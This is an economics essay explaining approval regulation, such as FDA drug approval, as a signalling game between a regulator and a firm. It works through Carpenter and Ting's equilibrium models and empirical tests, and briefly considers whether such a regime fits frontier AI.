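# Approval regulation as a game between regulator and firm, and whether it fits frontier AI

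## What approval regulation is and why a veto can produce information

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and may release it only if a regulator approves it after seeing the results. Prescription drugs are the standard example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can be sold in the United States, and dozens of other agencies, including the European Medicines Agency, do the same elsewhere. Since 2023, some researchers, companies and advocacy groups have proposed similar regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. These models are expensive to develop, and people can misuse them.

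Economists and political scientists study approval regulation as a game, meaning that each party's best choice depends on what the other will do. The regulator decides how much evidence to demand. The firm, which usually knows more about its product than the regulator, decides whether to pay for the tests, whether to continue after seeing early results, and whether to apply for approval at all. A veto may therefore have much of its effect before the regulator makes a decision.

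### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by the regulator's power to require tests before a later step, such as release, and its power to veto that step based on the data from those tests.

The regulation of new drugs is an example. A firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then in people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm, but less precisely. The firm then compiles the results, manufacturing data and much else into a large dossier, which the agency uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can still order further trials (Phase IV), monitor reports of side effects, require a new label or take the drug off the market.

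Either power can exist without the other. The US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no say over most of them before they reached the market. Congress added review before sale in 1938 and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Under plain licensing, by contrast, many governments require a fee, a form or some other procedure before a business may trade, but no experiment on what it sells. Under a disclosure duty, the firm must report what it knows, but may release the product whatever it reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, imposed such a duty by requiring developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. In an audit or inspection, an outsider examines the firm's products or records, often while sales continue. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval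 Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the work with Ezell, that the FDA treats most food this way. Under liability, a court orders a firm to pay for harm after someone has suffered it.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other. Firms follow the regulator's rules for running trials because they need the results to win approval, and the regulator writes those rules because it needs the results to make its decision. Most of the regime's cost comes from the trials rather than the decision. Because a drug company earns most from its newest products, even a profitable one has a long-run incentive to stay in good standing with the agency that will review its next drug.

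Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. We would expect this if firms test more diligently while permission to sell depends on the result. But the evidence is rough, because some of the remaining studies may have needed more time and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

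### Why a firm free to sell may not look for bad news

If the same firm could sell its drug without approval, it would still run some tests, because it would not want to spend years marketing a drug that clearly doesn't work. But it may prefer not to investigate harms that appear slowly and that victims cannot easily trace to their source. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) gives several reasons for this, drawing on earlier work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon.

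Safety research is expensive and seldom conclusive. Buyers cannot check a manufacturer's claims about long-term safety, so good results earn the firm little. A clean study shows only that the product did not cause a few kinds of harm in one setting, such as cancer in rats that ate it, while a bad result does damage to the firm's reputation that is very hard to repair. Liability ought to make firms careful, but it can further discourage them from doing research. An injured person must normally prove that the product caused the injury, and the firm's own research may be the best evidence of that.

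Wagner's examples include the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that the A.H. Robins Company sold in the early 1970s, before US law required approval for the riskiest medical devices. One of the company's research directors complained in a memo that the company lacked adequate animal data on long-term safety. In 1987 a Kansas court awarded punitive damages, citing evidence that Robins had commissioned studies and then dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavourable. Lawsuits revealed these facts, so the case cannot show how common such conduct is. It does show that a regulator has to deal with both firms' failure to investigate risks and their concealment of what they find.

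### Rules that force information

Lawyers call a rule information-forcing when it gives the better-informed party a reason to produce or reveal information. The idea comes from contract law, where courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some defaults differ from what most parties would want. Under these "penalty defaults", as they called them, at least one party dislikes the term enough to speak up and bargain for a different one.

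Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that he could not recover them unless the shipper had known of the special circumstances. A customer with an unusually large amount at stake therefore has to say so in advance, and the shipper can then charge more or take more care. If the court had ruled for the miller, such customers could have stayed silent and left the risk with the shipper.

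*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies this reasoning to public law. A regulator can set a harsh background rule and let firms escape it by offering an acceptable alternative. To get the alternative accepted, a firm tends to disclose what it knows, and it may also have to find out things that nobody knew before. This research matters more where the firm is best placed to do it. US wetlands law, one of Karkkainen's examples, broadly forbids the discharge of dredged material, but an applicant can obtain a permit by showing that no practicable alternative exists and limiting the damage.

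Karkkainen's paradigm example is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. A business must warn anyone it exposes to a listed carcinogen unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which the regulations set at one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Polluters could seldom be sure that a warning was adequate or that a court would accept their own risk assessment. Meeting a numerical limit would remove that uncertainty, but the state had to set the limit first, so polluters had reason to give it data. California set nearly three hundred such limits. David Roe, who helped write the measure, credited it with an 85 per cent fall in airborne carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, against 50 per cent nationally. Roe is not a neutral judge, and other disclosure rules and pollution standards also applied in those years, so the emissions figures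 are weaker evidence of the measure's effect than the number of limits set.

Drug approval fits the pattern, though Karkkainen's cases are environmental. The harsh default is that nobody may sell the drug, and the firm escapes it by producing evidence. The United States has a similar rule for pesticides. Wagner describes a core set of more than a hundred studies that bear on whether a new pesticide may enter the market. But *Legal Obstacles to Toxic Chemical Research* (Wagner and Gold, 2022) recounts that for ordinary industrial chemicals, Congress in the 1970s chose to respond to risks as they emerged instead of requiring an assessment before licensing. Under that law, the Environmental Protection Agency generally needed some reason to suspect a chemical before it could demand the tests needed to confirm or dispel the suspicion, so a manufacturer could benefit from not knowing its chemical's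 risks.

Article 5 of the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, instead bars a substance from the market unless someone has registered it where the regulation requires (REACH Online's *No data, no market* reproduces an older version). That forces information, but registration is not a regulator's finding that the substance is good enough to sell. The United States has since reformed its own chemicals law but, according to Hunton's *Reformed TSCA and REACH*, chose not to copy the European regime. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* uses "information-forcing" more broadly, applying it to the Toxics Release Inventory, under which US firms only have to disclose their releases of certain chemicals. All these rules bring out information, but with a veto the regulator also uses that information to decide whether to allow the product.

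### Beliefs, tests and the two kinds of error

In game theory, a firm's type is what it privately knows about its product. For a drug, this is what the firm has learned about the molecule before the official trials begin. The regulator cannot observe the firm's type, but can learn about it from the trial results and the firm's choices.

A regulator learns from trial results by updating its belief about a drug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 candidate drugs are good and 60 are weak, where a weak drug is one the regulator would refuse if it knew what the firm knows. A good drug passes the required trial 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent of the time (the false-pass rate, α). If every firm runs the trial, 32 good drugs and 6 weak ones pass. The regulator's belief that a given drug is good should then rise from 40 per cent to 84 per cent after a pass (32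 out of 38), or fall to 13 per cent after a failure (8 out of 62).

If the regulator approves every drug that passes, it makes two kinds of mistakes. The 6 weak drugs that pass are Type I errors, which expose patients to more liver damage than the drugs' benefits justify. The 8 good drugs that fail are Type II errors, which deprive patients of treatments that would have saved lives. Type II errors also include delays to good drugs and cases where a firm abandons a good drug because the trials cost too much. Both kinds of error persist in practice, but they are hard to count. Karen Lasser and colleagues, whom Wagner cites, reported in 2002 that a fifth of new drugs are found within 25 years to have serious adverse effects that were unknown or undisclosed at approval. Many of those drugs may still have been worth approving.

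More testing reduces both errors, at a price. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models the FDA as an agency that watches harm accumulate during review according to

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. Dividing by t gives an estimate of μ whose variance is σ²/t, so a review four times as long halves the typical error. Waiting therefore has a value of its own. Carpenter's agency does not approve a drug as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected harms; it holds out until the gain from approving also exceeds what it could still learn by waiting. Meanwhile patients go without.

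Carpenter takes the supply of drugs as given in this model. If firms can choose whether to apply, the regulator can also learn from their choices. In screening, the less-informed party sets terms that lead differently informed parties to act differently. For example, the regulator requires a costly trial of every applicant, and only firms that expect to pass are willing to pay for it. In signalling, the informed party moves first, as when a firm pays for a larger trial than the rules require to show its confidence.

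If the prospect of the trial leads firms to withdraw half of the weak drugs from the original 100, 40 good drugs and 30 weak ones remain. The regulator then puts the probability that a remaining drug is good at 57 per cent before any patient enrols, and at 91 per cent after the drug passes. Type I errors fall from 6 to 3, even though the trial is no more accurate than before. In a 2007 model, Carpenter and Michael Ting examined whether firms really would sort themselves in this way.

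However, the cost of testing alone removes products that earn little. It removes weak products in particular only if the firm expects them to fail the test. In 1991 the legal scholar John Applegate, whom Wagner quotes, noted that one justification for demanding new data on existing pesticides was that owners of "marginally useful registrations" would drop them rather than pay for the research. But a pesticide can be marginal because few people buy it, and still be perfectly safe.

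### What makes the regime workable for drugs

None of this reasoning helps a regulator who cannot find the product or tell whether anyone has tested it. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that support approval regulation in medicine:

- The regulator can identify what it is regulating. For drugs this is the molecule, which the law helps to define through categories such as the "investigational new drug".
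- It can identify the firms. Development is costly and patents require a claimant, so the companies behind new molecules are usually well known.
- Test methods exist that find and measure the risks. Researchers know to look for liver damage, for example, and trials are often large enough for ordinary statistics to apply.
- The regulator can observe that a required test has taken place, because drugs under study are registered and hospitals, funders and outside scientists are involved.
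- Firms cannot easily develop and sell a product in secret. Insurers, for one, pay for treatments that appear on recognised lists.
- The industry and the institutions around it make all this manageable. Firms are not too numerous to watch, and doctors and other professions enforce standards of their own.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that regulation itself helped create several of these conditions over most of a century. They doubt that frontier AI meets them yet, mainly because testing rules would be hard to enforce and catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators, but they do not rule out that it could later.

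Their list concerns whether a regulator could run such a regime. The game between regulator and firm also requires that the regime change what the firm chooses to do, which for frontier AI depends on four assumptions. First, testing must take money or time that the developer cannot recover after a refusal. Otherwise a developer with a weak model loses nothing by applying. Second, the veto must be credible, so that the developer expects a refusal if the evidence is poor, however much money and political support the model has. Third, the tests must be informative, with weak models failing clearly more often than good ones. Fourth, the product must stay fixed. A drug company cannot alter a molecule after a failed trial and still call it the same drug, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model, or change the software around it, and submit a version that passes.

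## How a veto leads a firm to test, submit or withdraw

The example of 100 candidate drugs assumed that half of the weak ones would drop out before the trial. A theory of approval regulation has to explain how many firms drop out and why the others go ahead. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, built what they believed was the first formal model of this. In it, the firm decides whether to submit a product by anticipating the regulator's response, and the regulator takes that reasoning into account when judging each submission.

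### The firm, the regulator and the tests

The model has one regulator and one firm with one product. The product has a quality, x, between 0 and 1, which neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly. If the product reaches the market, the firm earns x. The chance that the product passes any single test is also x, so a better product passes more often, but no single test establishes its quality.

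The firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does. Carpenter and Ting treat this private knowledge as equivalent to the results of n past tests, of which a high-type product has passed m and a low-type product m − 1. The regulator knows n, m and the share p of products that are high-type, but not the type of the product under review.

Suppose, for example, that n = 10, m = 3 and p = 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they meet all the model's conditions. A high-type product has passed 3 of 10 tests and a low-type product 2 of 10, so their expected qualities are 0.30 and 0.20. Each new test adds one to the number of tests and, if the product passes, one to the number of passes. If a low-type product passes its next test, its expected quality rises from 2/10 to 3/11, or 0.273.

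The firm first chooses whether to test the product, submit it for approval or withdraw it. The firm and the regulator both see the result of any test. After one test the firm has the same three options, and after two it must submit or withdraw. Each test costs the firm c_e (0.003 in the example) and a submission costs c_s (0.15). If the firm submits, the regulator approves or refuses, and the game ends.

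The regulator gains x − k from approving a product of quality x, where k is its approval standard (here 0.32), and nothing from refusing one. The firm would like to sell a product of any quality, but the regulator wants only products whose quality is at least k. Carpenter and Ting suggest that this difference could reflect the caution of citizens or legislators who fear a safety disaster.

Expected quality depends on the product's type and its test record:

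| Test record | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| One pass | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| One fail | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| Two passes | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| One pass and one fail | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Two fails | 0.250 | 0.167 |

No untested product reaches 0.32. A high-type product needs one pass to reach it, and a low-type product needs two. To ensure this always holds, Carpenter and Ting require k to lie between m/n and (m + 1)/(n + 2), which are 0.30 and 0.333 here.

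If the regulator had no veto, the firm would sell either type untested. It cannot lose money on a sale, because x is never negative, so no test result could change its decision and even 0.003 spent on testing would be wasted. The average quality of products on the market would be 0.23 (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.20), which is 0.09 below what the regulator wants.

In the model, the firm does not have to test, and the regulator cannot ask for more evidence. The firm tests only because it knows that the regulator would refuse an untested product. Real approval regulators can also require tests, so the model isolates the effect of the veto.

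### Why the regulator cannot approve every product that passes

*A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), an earlier draft, includes a simpler game with only one test, which makes the basic difficulty easier to see. If the firm tests 1,000 products, of which 300 are high-type and 700 low-type, 90 of the high-type products (30 per cent) and 140 of the low-type ones (20 per cent) pass.

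If the regulator approved every product that passed, firms would submit all 230, with an average quality of 0.308, and the regulator would do better to refuse them. If firms submitted only the 90 high-type products, the average quality would be 0.364 and the regulator would approve them all. Every firm with a low-type product that had passed would then want to submit it too, so neither situation can last.

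In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Carpenter and Ting use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires the regulator to update its beliefs correctly from what it sees. In the one-test game, some firms with low-type products drop out, just enough to raise the average submission to 0.32. Approving and refusing are then equally good for the regulator, so it is willing to approve some submissions and refuse others. It refuses just often enough that a firm with a low-type product gains nothing by taking part.

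In the example, firms test 59 per cent of low-type products and withdraw the other 41 per cent untested, and the regulator refuses 39.5 per cent of submissions. A low-type product that has passed the test is then worth 0.605 × 0.273 − 0.15 = 0.015 to its firm. A low-type product has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so the expected value of testing it is 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003, which equals the cost of the test.

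Neither the firm nor the regulator has to choose at random for this to work. We can read the 59 per cent as the share of firms with low-type products that go ahead, and the refusal rate as firms' uncertainty about how a review will turn out.

### The early-submission equilibrium

When the firm can run two tests, both types always take the first one, because Carpenter and Ting keep costs low enough to make it worthwhile. In what they call the early-submission equilibrium, a firm whose high-type product passes its first test submits it immediately. A firm with a low-type product that has passed submits it with probability

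pm(m + 1 − k(n + 1)) / [(1 − p)(m − 1)(k(n + 1) − m)] = 0.432/0.728 = 0.593,

and otherwise tests it again. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. A submission with one pass is worth 0.364 if it is high-type and 0.273 if it is low-type, so the average is 0.32 only when 52 per cent of submissions are high-type. Since 90 high-type products pass, about 83 low-type ones must accompany them, which is 59 per cent of the 140 that passed.

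After a fail, a firm with a high-type product always tests again. A firm with a low-type product usually gives up, and similar arithmetic shows how often. Of the 210 high-type products that fail, 57.3 pass a second test. Submissions with a fail and then a pass average 0.32 only when 84 per cent of them are high-type, so 10.9 low-type products must accompany the 57.3. If firms retested all 560 low-type products that fail, 101.8 would pass. They therefore retest a share of 10.9/101.8 = 0.107 and withdraw the other 89 per cent. The regulator, for its part, refuses a submission with a single pass with probability

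(n − m + 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 1)c_e/m − (n − m + 1)c_s/m = 0.667 + 0.011 − 0.400 = 0.278.

If the product failed once and then passed, the probability of refusal is

1 − [(n + 2)/m] × [(n + 1)c_e/(m − 1) + c_s] = 1 − 4 × 0.1665 = 0.334.

The regulator approves every product with two passes and refuses any product without a pass. It would also refuse a product that passed and then failed, so firms withdraw those. The 1,000 products end up as follows, rounded to whole products:

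| What happens | High type | Low type | Regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, firm submits | 90 | 83 | 28% |
| Passes twice, firm submits | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Passes, then fails, firm withdraws | 0 | 41 | – |
| Fails, firm withdraws | 0 | 500 | – |
| Fails, then passes, firm submits | 57 | 11 | 33% |
| Fails twice, firm withdraws | 153 | 49 | – |

Submissions with a single pass average exactly 0.32, since 0.52 × 0.364 + 0.48 × 0.273 = 0.32. Those that failed first and then passed also average 0.32, because 84 per cent of them are high-type and 0.84 × 0.333 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.32. Only the 16 products with two passes average more, at 0.333.

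A firm whose low-type product has passed one test has the same expected payoff whether it submits or tests again. If it submits, the regulator approves with probability 0.722, so the firm's expected payoff is 0.722 × 0.273 − 0.15 = 0.047. If it tests again, the product has a 27.3 per cent chance of passing, and a second pass guarantees approval, so the expected payoff is 0.273 × (0.333 − 0.15) − 0.003, which is also 0.047. If the regulator approved more often, all these firms would submit without testing again, and the average submission would fall below the regulator's standard.

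After a fail, the firm can withdraw and get nothing, or test again. A low-type product has a 2 in 11 chance of passing a second test, and a pass is then worth 0.666 × 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.0165. The expected payoff before paying for the test is therefore 0.003, which would only just cover its price. A high-type product has a 3 in 11 chance of passing and is worth more if it passes, so its firm can expect to come out 0.017 ahead.

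Firms drop 743 of the 1,000 products and the regulator refuses only 71, so counting only refusals would miss most of the veto's effect. There is some evidence that firms react to regulators in this way. Carpenter found in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium* that bad news from the FDA about one company's drug led other companies to abandon more projects.

### When the better product gets fewer tests

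In ordinary models of costly signalling, the better type invests more in the signal. The classic example, from the economist Michael Spence in the 1970s, is education. If studying is harder for less productive workers, more productive workers can prove their ability by earning degrees that the others would not find worthwhile.

In Carpenter and Ting's early-submission equilibrium, the opposite happens after a first pass. Firms with high-type products stop testing, while 41 per cent of those with low-type products run another test. The regulator can therefore infer that any product tested again after a pass is low-type. It still approves a product that passes twice, because two passes are enough even for a low-type one, but it is certain to reject a product that fails the second test.

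A firm with a high-type product doesn't want to gather more evidence, because it can expect 0.722 × 0.364 − 0.15 = 0.113 if it submits straight away and only 0.094 if it tests again. If the product failed that test, its expected quality would be 0.333, which is still good enough, but the regulator would take it for a low-type product worth 0.25. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), which itself studies regulators that can commit to a standard, describes the firm in Carpenter and Ting's model as signalling quality through the time at which it submits.

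In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) found a similar pattern, which they call countersignalling. In one of their examples, job applicants have productivities of 400, 700 or 900, and the employer pays what it believes an applicant is worth. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises the best applicants, always criticises the worst and is equally likely to do either for the middle group. Middling applicants mention their good grades and receive 700. If they kept quiet, they would be equally likely to pass for the best or the worst, and would average only 650. The best applicants trust the reference and keep quiet. If they mentioned their grades, the employer would think they were middling and pay them 700 instead of 900.

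In both models, the better type can do less to prove its quality because the other side has some further evidence of it. But the best job applicants keep quiet partly to avoid looking average, while a firm with a high-type product stops testing because its existing evidence is good enough and the next result might be bad.

The reversal applies only after a pass, so a long test record is not always a bad sign in the model. The 2004 draft describes high types as often making the least effort, but in the worked example high-type products average more tests overall, 1.7 each against about 1.17 for low-type products. This is because firms keep testing the high-type products that fail and drop most of the low-type ones.

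### The late-submission equilibrium

Early submission also requires that a firm with a high-type product would rather face the regulator now than test again. The condition for this is

c_s − c_e > m(m + 1)/[(n + 1)(n + 2)],

and in the example 0.147 is comfortably above 0.091. One might expect cheap tests to encourage a firm to wait and run another. Here they encourage early submission, because they give firms with low-type products a good alternative to submitting. The regulator then needs to refuse fewer early submissions to keep those firms at bay, and firms with high-type products benefit.

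Submission costs have the opposite effect. If c_s were only 0.08, submitting a low-type product would cost so little that the regulator would have to refuse 46 per cent of products with one pass. A firm with a high-type product would then expect 0.115 from submitting and 0.119 from testing again, so it would test again, and the early-submission equilibrium would no longer exist.

In the late-submission equilibrium, the regulator refuses any product tested only once, and every firm whose product passes the first test runs a second. This equilibrium can sustain itself. If a firm did submit after one test, the regulator would not know how to interpret the submission, and Carpenter and Ting assume that it would fall back on its initial belief that 30 per cent of products are high-type. A product with one pass would then have an expected quality of 0.30, and the regulator would refuse it.

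This equilibrium exists whenever the regulator's standard is above 0.308, the average quality of all products that pass a first test. With a standard of 0.32, the example has both equilibria. Carpenter and Ting don't choose between them in the published paper, although the 2004 draft assumed that early submission would prevail. If the standard were 0.308 or lower, the regulator would approve every product with one pass, whatever its type, and only the early-submission equilibrium would remain. The same would happen at a standard of 0.32 if at least 42 per cent of products were high-type, because the average quality of products that pass a first test would then meet the standard.

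In the late-submission equilibrium, 71 of the 1,000 products pass both tests, and the regulator approves them all. When a product passes the first test but fails the second, the firm always submits it if it is high-type, but only 11 per cent of the time if it is low-type. The regulator refuses 40 per cent of these submissions. Products that fail the first test have the same outcomes as under early submission. The regulator approves 157 products in total.

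Both sides do at least as well under late submission in this example. A firm whose high-type product has passed once can expect 0.126 instead of 0.113, a firm whose low-type product has passed once still expects 0.047, and the regulator's total gain rises from 0.2 to 3.7 per 1,000 products. But neither player in the model loses anything by waiting, whereas in practice a drug company loses sales and patients go untreated. Carpenter and Ting do count the delay as a Type II error, which here affects the 90 high-type products that were good enough after one test but had to undergo a second. Of those, 33 passed again.

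### What the veto cannot remove

Carpenter and Ting define errors by the quality that someone who knew both the product's type and its test results would have expected at the time. An approval is a Type I error if that expected quality was below k, and a refusal is a Type II error if it was above k. Approving a product whose expected quality was above k is therefore not an error, even if the product later turns out badly.

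By this measure, the 2004 draft shows that a regulator that knew each product's type, and could run the tests itself, would make no errors at all. It would test high-type products until one test succeeded, drop low-type products after a single fail, and approve those that passed twice. The outcomes per 1,000 products compare as follows:

| | No veto | Early submission | Late submission | Informed regulator |
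|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the market | 1,000 | 186 | 157 | 185 |
| Type I errors | 1,000 | 67 | 14 | 0 |
| Type II errors, by refusal | 0 | 44 | 42 | 0 |
| Type II errors, by delay | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Under early submission, the regulator approves almost exactly as many products as an informed regulator would, but more than a third of the products it approves should not be on the market.

The veto is good at removing the worst products but much less good at removing those just below the standard. After one fail, a low-type product has an expected quality of 0.182, and firms withdraw 500 of the 560 such products without another test. But the regulator approves 60 low-type products with one pass and an expected quality of 0.273, because their records look the same as those of high-type products with an expected quality of 0.364. If it refused every product with one pass, it would also refuse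 the 65 high-type products it now approves at that stage. It already refuses 25 high-type products with one pass and another 19 that failed and then passed.

More accurate tests would reduce the problem. In the example, a high-type product passes only 30 per cent of the time and a low-type one 20 per cent, so a single result is weak evidence of the product's type. Carpenter and Ting make the pass rate depend on quality, so two products of nearly equal quality always have similar test records.

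The veto's value also depends on the alternative. Without a veto, the regulator would lose 90 on 1,000 products, on the scale of x − k. With one, under early submission, it gains only about 0.2. A table in the 2004 draft gives this gain as zero because it omits the few products that pass twice. Banning everything would also give the regulator zero. By its own standard, the regulator therefore gains a great deal from stopping bad products but almost nothing from approving good ones, because the low-type products submitted alongside them cancel nearly all the benefit. Firms do better than under a ban, since they earn x on every approved product.

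### How costs and the length of testing change the errors

Changing one number at a time shows how the errors respond. The figures below are percentages of submissions in the early-submission equilibrium.

| | One pass: Type I | One pass: Type II | Fail then pass: Type I | Fail then pass: Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 34.7 | 14.4 | 10.7 | 28.1 |
| Test cost 0.001 instead of 0.003 | 35.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 31.8 |
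| Submission cost 0.20 instead of 0.15 | 41.1 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Standard 0.33 instead of 0.32 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 2.7 | 32.1 |

A higher submission cost makes the regulator more lenient because it makes an application more credible. A firm with a low-type product is more reluctant to submit it, so the regulator doesn't need to refuse as often to discourage it. The mix of products stays the same, with 52 per cent high-type among those with one pass, because the regulator still has to be indifferent between approving and refusing. Since the regulator approves more of that mix, Type I errors (approving low-type products) rise and Type II errors (refusing high-type ones) fall, however long the testing lasted.

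The effect of test cost depends on the result of the first test. After a pass, the firm's alternative to submitting a low-type product is to test it again. Cheaper tests make that more attractive, so fewer firms are tempted to submit early and the regulator can approve more often. Type I errors rise and Type II errors fall. After a fail, the firm's alternative to testing again is to withdraw. Cheaper tests make it more tempting to keep testing a low-type product in the hope of a lucky pass, so the regulator has to refuse more of the products that fail and then pass. Type I errors then fall and Type II errors rise.

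Most of this logic no longer applies when costs are high enough. If the submission cost were 0.24, a firm with a low-type product would always withdraw it after a fail. Every product that failed and later passed would then be high-type, and the regulator could approve them all without error. But it would also approve 96 per cent of products with one pass, nearly half of them low-type. Carpenter and Ting conclude that, for a given length of testing, no choice of costs reduces both kinds of error.

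A stricter standard reduces Type I errors and increases Type II errors by changing what firms submit and withdraw. The regulator refuses the same share of each kind of submission as before, because its refusal rates depend on the firm's costs and not on k. When the standard rises from 0.32 to 0.33, firms submit 38 per cent of low-type products after a first pass, down from 59 per cent, and withdraw 98 per cent of those that fail, up from 89 per cent.

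Carpenter and Ting limit the test cost so that it can never be enough on its own to keep a firm from testing. In the example the limit is about 0.0038, little more than 1 per cent of what a high-type product is expected to earn. Changing the test cost within that limit can move the refusal rate by at most 1.4 percentage points after one pass, and by about 8 after a fail and a pass. The logic of the reversal is therefore clear, but with these numbers its effect on early submissions is small. The model also cannot show what happens when testing is expensive enough to drive products away.

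Its costs also fit drug development awkwardly. A submission in the example costs 50 times as much as a test, and the condition for early submission always requires a submission to cost more than a test. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that clinical trials cost companies far more than preparing an application. But they include the expected delay during review in the cost of submitting, which could make that cost much larger, since a firm earns nothing from a new drug while it waits.

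Carpenter and Ting treat a low test cost as the sign of a large company that has run many trials before. The regulator would then approve such companies' early submissions slightly more often, even though it has no bias towards them and they have no political influence over it. More of those approvals would be mistaken. Among drugs with long development, larger companies should instead have fewer mistaken approvals than smaller ones. Carpenter and Ting then looked for this reversal in the FDA's record.

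## What drug approvals show about the model's predictions

Carpenter and Ting could not see directly which FDA approvals were mistakes, so they looked for signs of trouble after approval. Their first dataset came from a 1990 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, on drugs the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985. The report described the serious new risks added to each drug's label after approval, and Carpenter and Ting used the number of lines in each description as a measure of error. Half of the 196 drugs had no lines, the average was 5.6, and the maximum was 48.

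The second set covered 1,071 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1984. Here an approval counted as a Type I error if a recall later removed the drug from the market in at least one other highly developed country, which happened to 6.1 per cent of the drugs. An alternative measure counted the 2.9 per cent that never entered five or more of those markets.

### The reversal among experienced firms

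Carpenter and Ting had no data on what each firm paid to run a trial. As a proxy, they used the firm's experience, measured by the number of investigational drugs it had already developed when it applied. The predicted reversal should appear only among firms whose trials are already cheap, so they divided the drugs into four groups and estimated the effect of experience in each, comparing each firm with itself over time.

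| Firms and length of development | Predicted effect of more experience on errors | Label changes | Foreign recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, short | More | More (18 drugs) or unclear (34 drugs) | Unclear (151 drugs) |
| Experienced, long | Fewer | Fewer (66 or 50 drugs) | Fewer (286 drugs) |
| Inexperienced, short | None | Unclear (19 or 31 drugs) | Unclear (132 drugs) |
| Inexperienced, long | None | Unclear (93 or 81 drugs) | Unclear (457 drugs) |

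The label data have two counts per group because Carpenter and Ting tried two cutoffs between short and long development, six years and eight years. For recalls, they used a ten-year cutoff. "Unclear" means the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The second row shows the main result. Among experienced firms with long development, a one-standard-deviation rise in experience (roughly four and a half times as many earlier drugs) was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in foreign recalls. That effect is suspiciously large, since it would eliminate nearly all the group's recalls. A simpler linear version of the regression gives a fall of about 6 points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (a less than 5 per cent chance of so large an estimate if there were no real effect). In the label data, the fall was at most about half a line of text.

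The evidence for the first row is much weaker. It comes from 18 drugs and disappears when the dividing line moves from six years to eight. The results for inexperienced firms agree with the model, but the samples of 19 and 31 drugs were probably too small to detect a moderate effect.

The error measures are also indirect. In the model, whether an approval is an error depends on the evidence available at the time, whereas a recall reflects what people learned later. Merck recalled the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a new trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. The recall doesn't show whether the FDA should have refused the drug on the evidence it had at approval. Carpenter and Ting point out that a drug may also be missing from foreign markets because its maker chose not to sell it there.

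Part of the fall in recalls could also be due to time on the market. A firm gains experience over time, so the drugs it develops with more experience are its later ones, which have had fewer years in which a recall could happen. But the short-development group shows no such fall.

### Faster reviews and mistaken approvals

The model also predicts fewer mistaken approvals when submission is cheaper. To test this, Carpenter and Ting used the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charged firms a fee with each application. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and speed up reviews. The fees ranged from about $240,000 to $1 million, while the FDA estimated that each extra month on the market was worth an average of $10 million to a company. Carpenter and Ting therefore treated the law as reducing the overall cost of submission.

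In all four of their main estimates, faster review was associated with fewer errors, but only the two that used absence from foreign markets were statistically significant. Other changes after 1992, such as better methods of detecting hazards, could have produced the same pattern. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines had more safety problems on the market. Both findings could be true, because a law might improve approvals on average while making the most hurried ones worse. The 2007 model does not allow for hurried review, because its regulator never runs short of time.

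### Whether firms drop weak drugs themselves

All these tests used approved drugs, so they provide little evidence about the model's most important claim, that firms withdraw most weak products before the regulator sees them. Carpenter and Ting's wider database provides some preliminary evidence. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of human testing, firms had submitted 2,789, or 16.7 per cent, to the FDA. They had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved.

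We would expect a low submission rate if firms anticipated refusal, but we would also expect one if the regulator had no veto. Trials show that many drugs do not work, and a company might not want to sell those even if it were free to. Other drugs work but would earn too little to be worth pursuing. Arora and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air*, analysed more than 3,000 American drug projects from 1980 to 1994 and treated the choice of which compounds to advance as depending on commercial prospects as well as technical promise.

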